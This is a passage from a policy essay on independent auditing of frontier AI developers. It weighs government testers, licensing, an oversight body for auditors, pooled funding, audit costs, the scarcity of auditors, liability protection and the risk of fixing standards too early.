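| Follow-up | Recommendations, and new reviews after major changes | Depends on the state | Voluntary |

Government testers are the most clearly independent, because a developer can't hire or dismiss them. But the federal program is voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)).

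The framework for these reviews was ready by August 1, but developers including Anthropic and OpenAI still had not seen the details shortly before the White House briefed them (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On September 9, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Even if the test questions have to stay secret, the government could publish what it tests for and what counts as a failure.

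Licensing gives a state some power over auditors, because it can put them out of business by revoking their licenses. This helps only if the state checks their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that inspects the accountants of US listed companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. To catch invented results, it would need to repeat some of the tests, as engineers did in Gujarat, and not just read the auditor's files.

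An industry standards body could write criteria for any of these auditors. Under the accord, the six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They know the technology and could revise the standards quickly, but they would be writing the criteria for their own audits. The European Contact Group's guidance shows how an industry can settle on a cautious common position, although auditors wrote that guidance, not the companies being audited. Public drafts, outside members and final government approval would reduce the risk of companies writing standards that favor themselves.

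### Who should pay?

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, it recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Disclosure lets readers discount a suspicious report, but it doesn't make the auditor less financially dependent on the company.

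A shared pool, like the one in the Gujarat experiment, would break that link. If each of the six signatories paid $10 million a year into a fund, a manager, who would have to be independent of the signatories, could assign auditors and pay them from the $60 million. Random assignment would work less well than among hundreds of factories, because there may be few eligible auditors. If only four can do the work and three have advised the company, only one can be assigned.

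Solarova and colleagues mention two other options that policymakers have overlooked, rotating audit firms and using state-funded auditing bodies. Rotation alone would not have stopped X from choosing a more cautious auditor, and might have made the switch look routine, so someone other than the audited company would also have to assign the auditor. With state funding, the client no longer pays the auditor, but a legislature can cut the auditor's budget after an unwelcome report. Nobody has tested any of these arrangements on AI developers.

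### Costs, scarce auditors and premature standards

A yearly audit could hurt small developers. A $2 million audit would cost 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $20 million. Desai warns that if small firms can't afford audits, there will be gaps across the market. Lawmakers can exempt them, as the DSA does with its threshold of 45 million users, or charge fees in proportion to revenue. But a small company can also train a dangerous model, so user numbers and revenue are poor guides to which AI developers need an audit. A cheap early test of what a model can do would be a better guide to who needs the full audit.

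There may also be too few auditors. If each signatory needed a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, the six would need 36 specialists at about the same time, from the same small pool that developers hire from. Desai suggests combining technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, with accountants, who know how to examine controls and evidence. This would help, but the accountants would be easier to find, and a team with one overworked technical expert would probably drift toward reviewing documents. California's ban on unregistered auditors could make the shortage worse at first if registration is slow. Regulators could start with fewer companies and insist on thorough audits.

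Lawmakers might also offer legal protection to developers that pass an audit. If a developer faces a 2% chance of a $5 billion claim, its expected cost is $100 million. A certificate that blocked the claim would be worth up to that much to the company, even if the audit made nothing safer, and a lenient auditor could charge more for it. Supporters can reply that protection encourages companies to invite scrutiny they would otherwise avoid. A safer rule would let courts consider the audit as evidence of care but give it no weight if the company withheld information or ignored a finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes legal protection for a different group, auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices.

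The objection that governments may fix standards too early is harder to answer. *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act before they have evidence, but people may come to harm if they wait. For example, an auditor required to run a list of tests from 2026 could still be running them in 2028, after they have stopped being useful.

The DSA left its terms open, and platforms supplied definitions that auditors accepted. A law could instead require every auditor to state the measure, the sample size, the error rate and the limit used to judge it, and let a body set the numbers and revise them every year. Under such a rule, EY could still have accepted the ages that Facebook's users stated, but it would have had to report how often they were wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that an audit's conclusions should lapse when their assumptions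 no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model.
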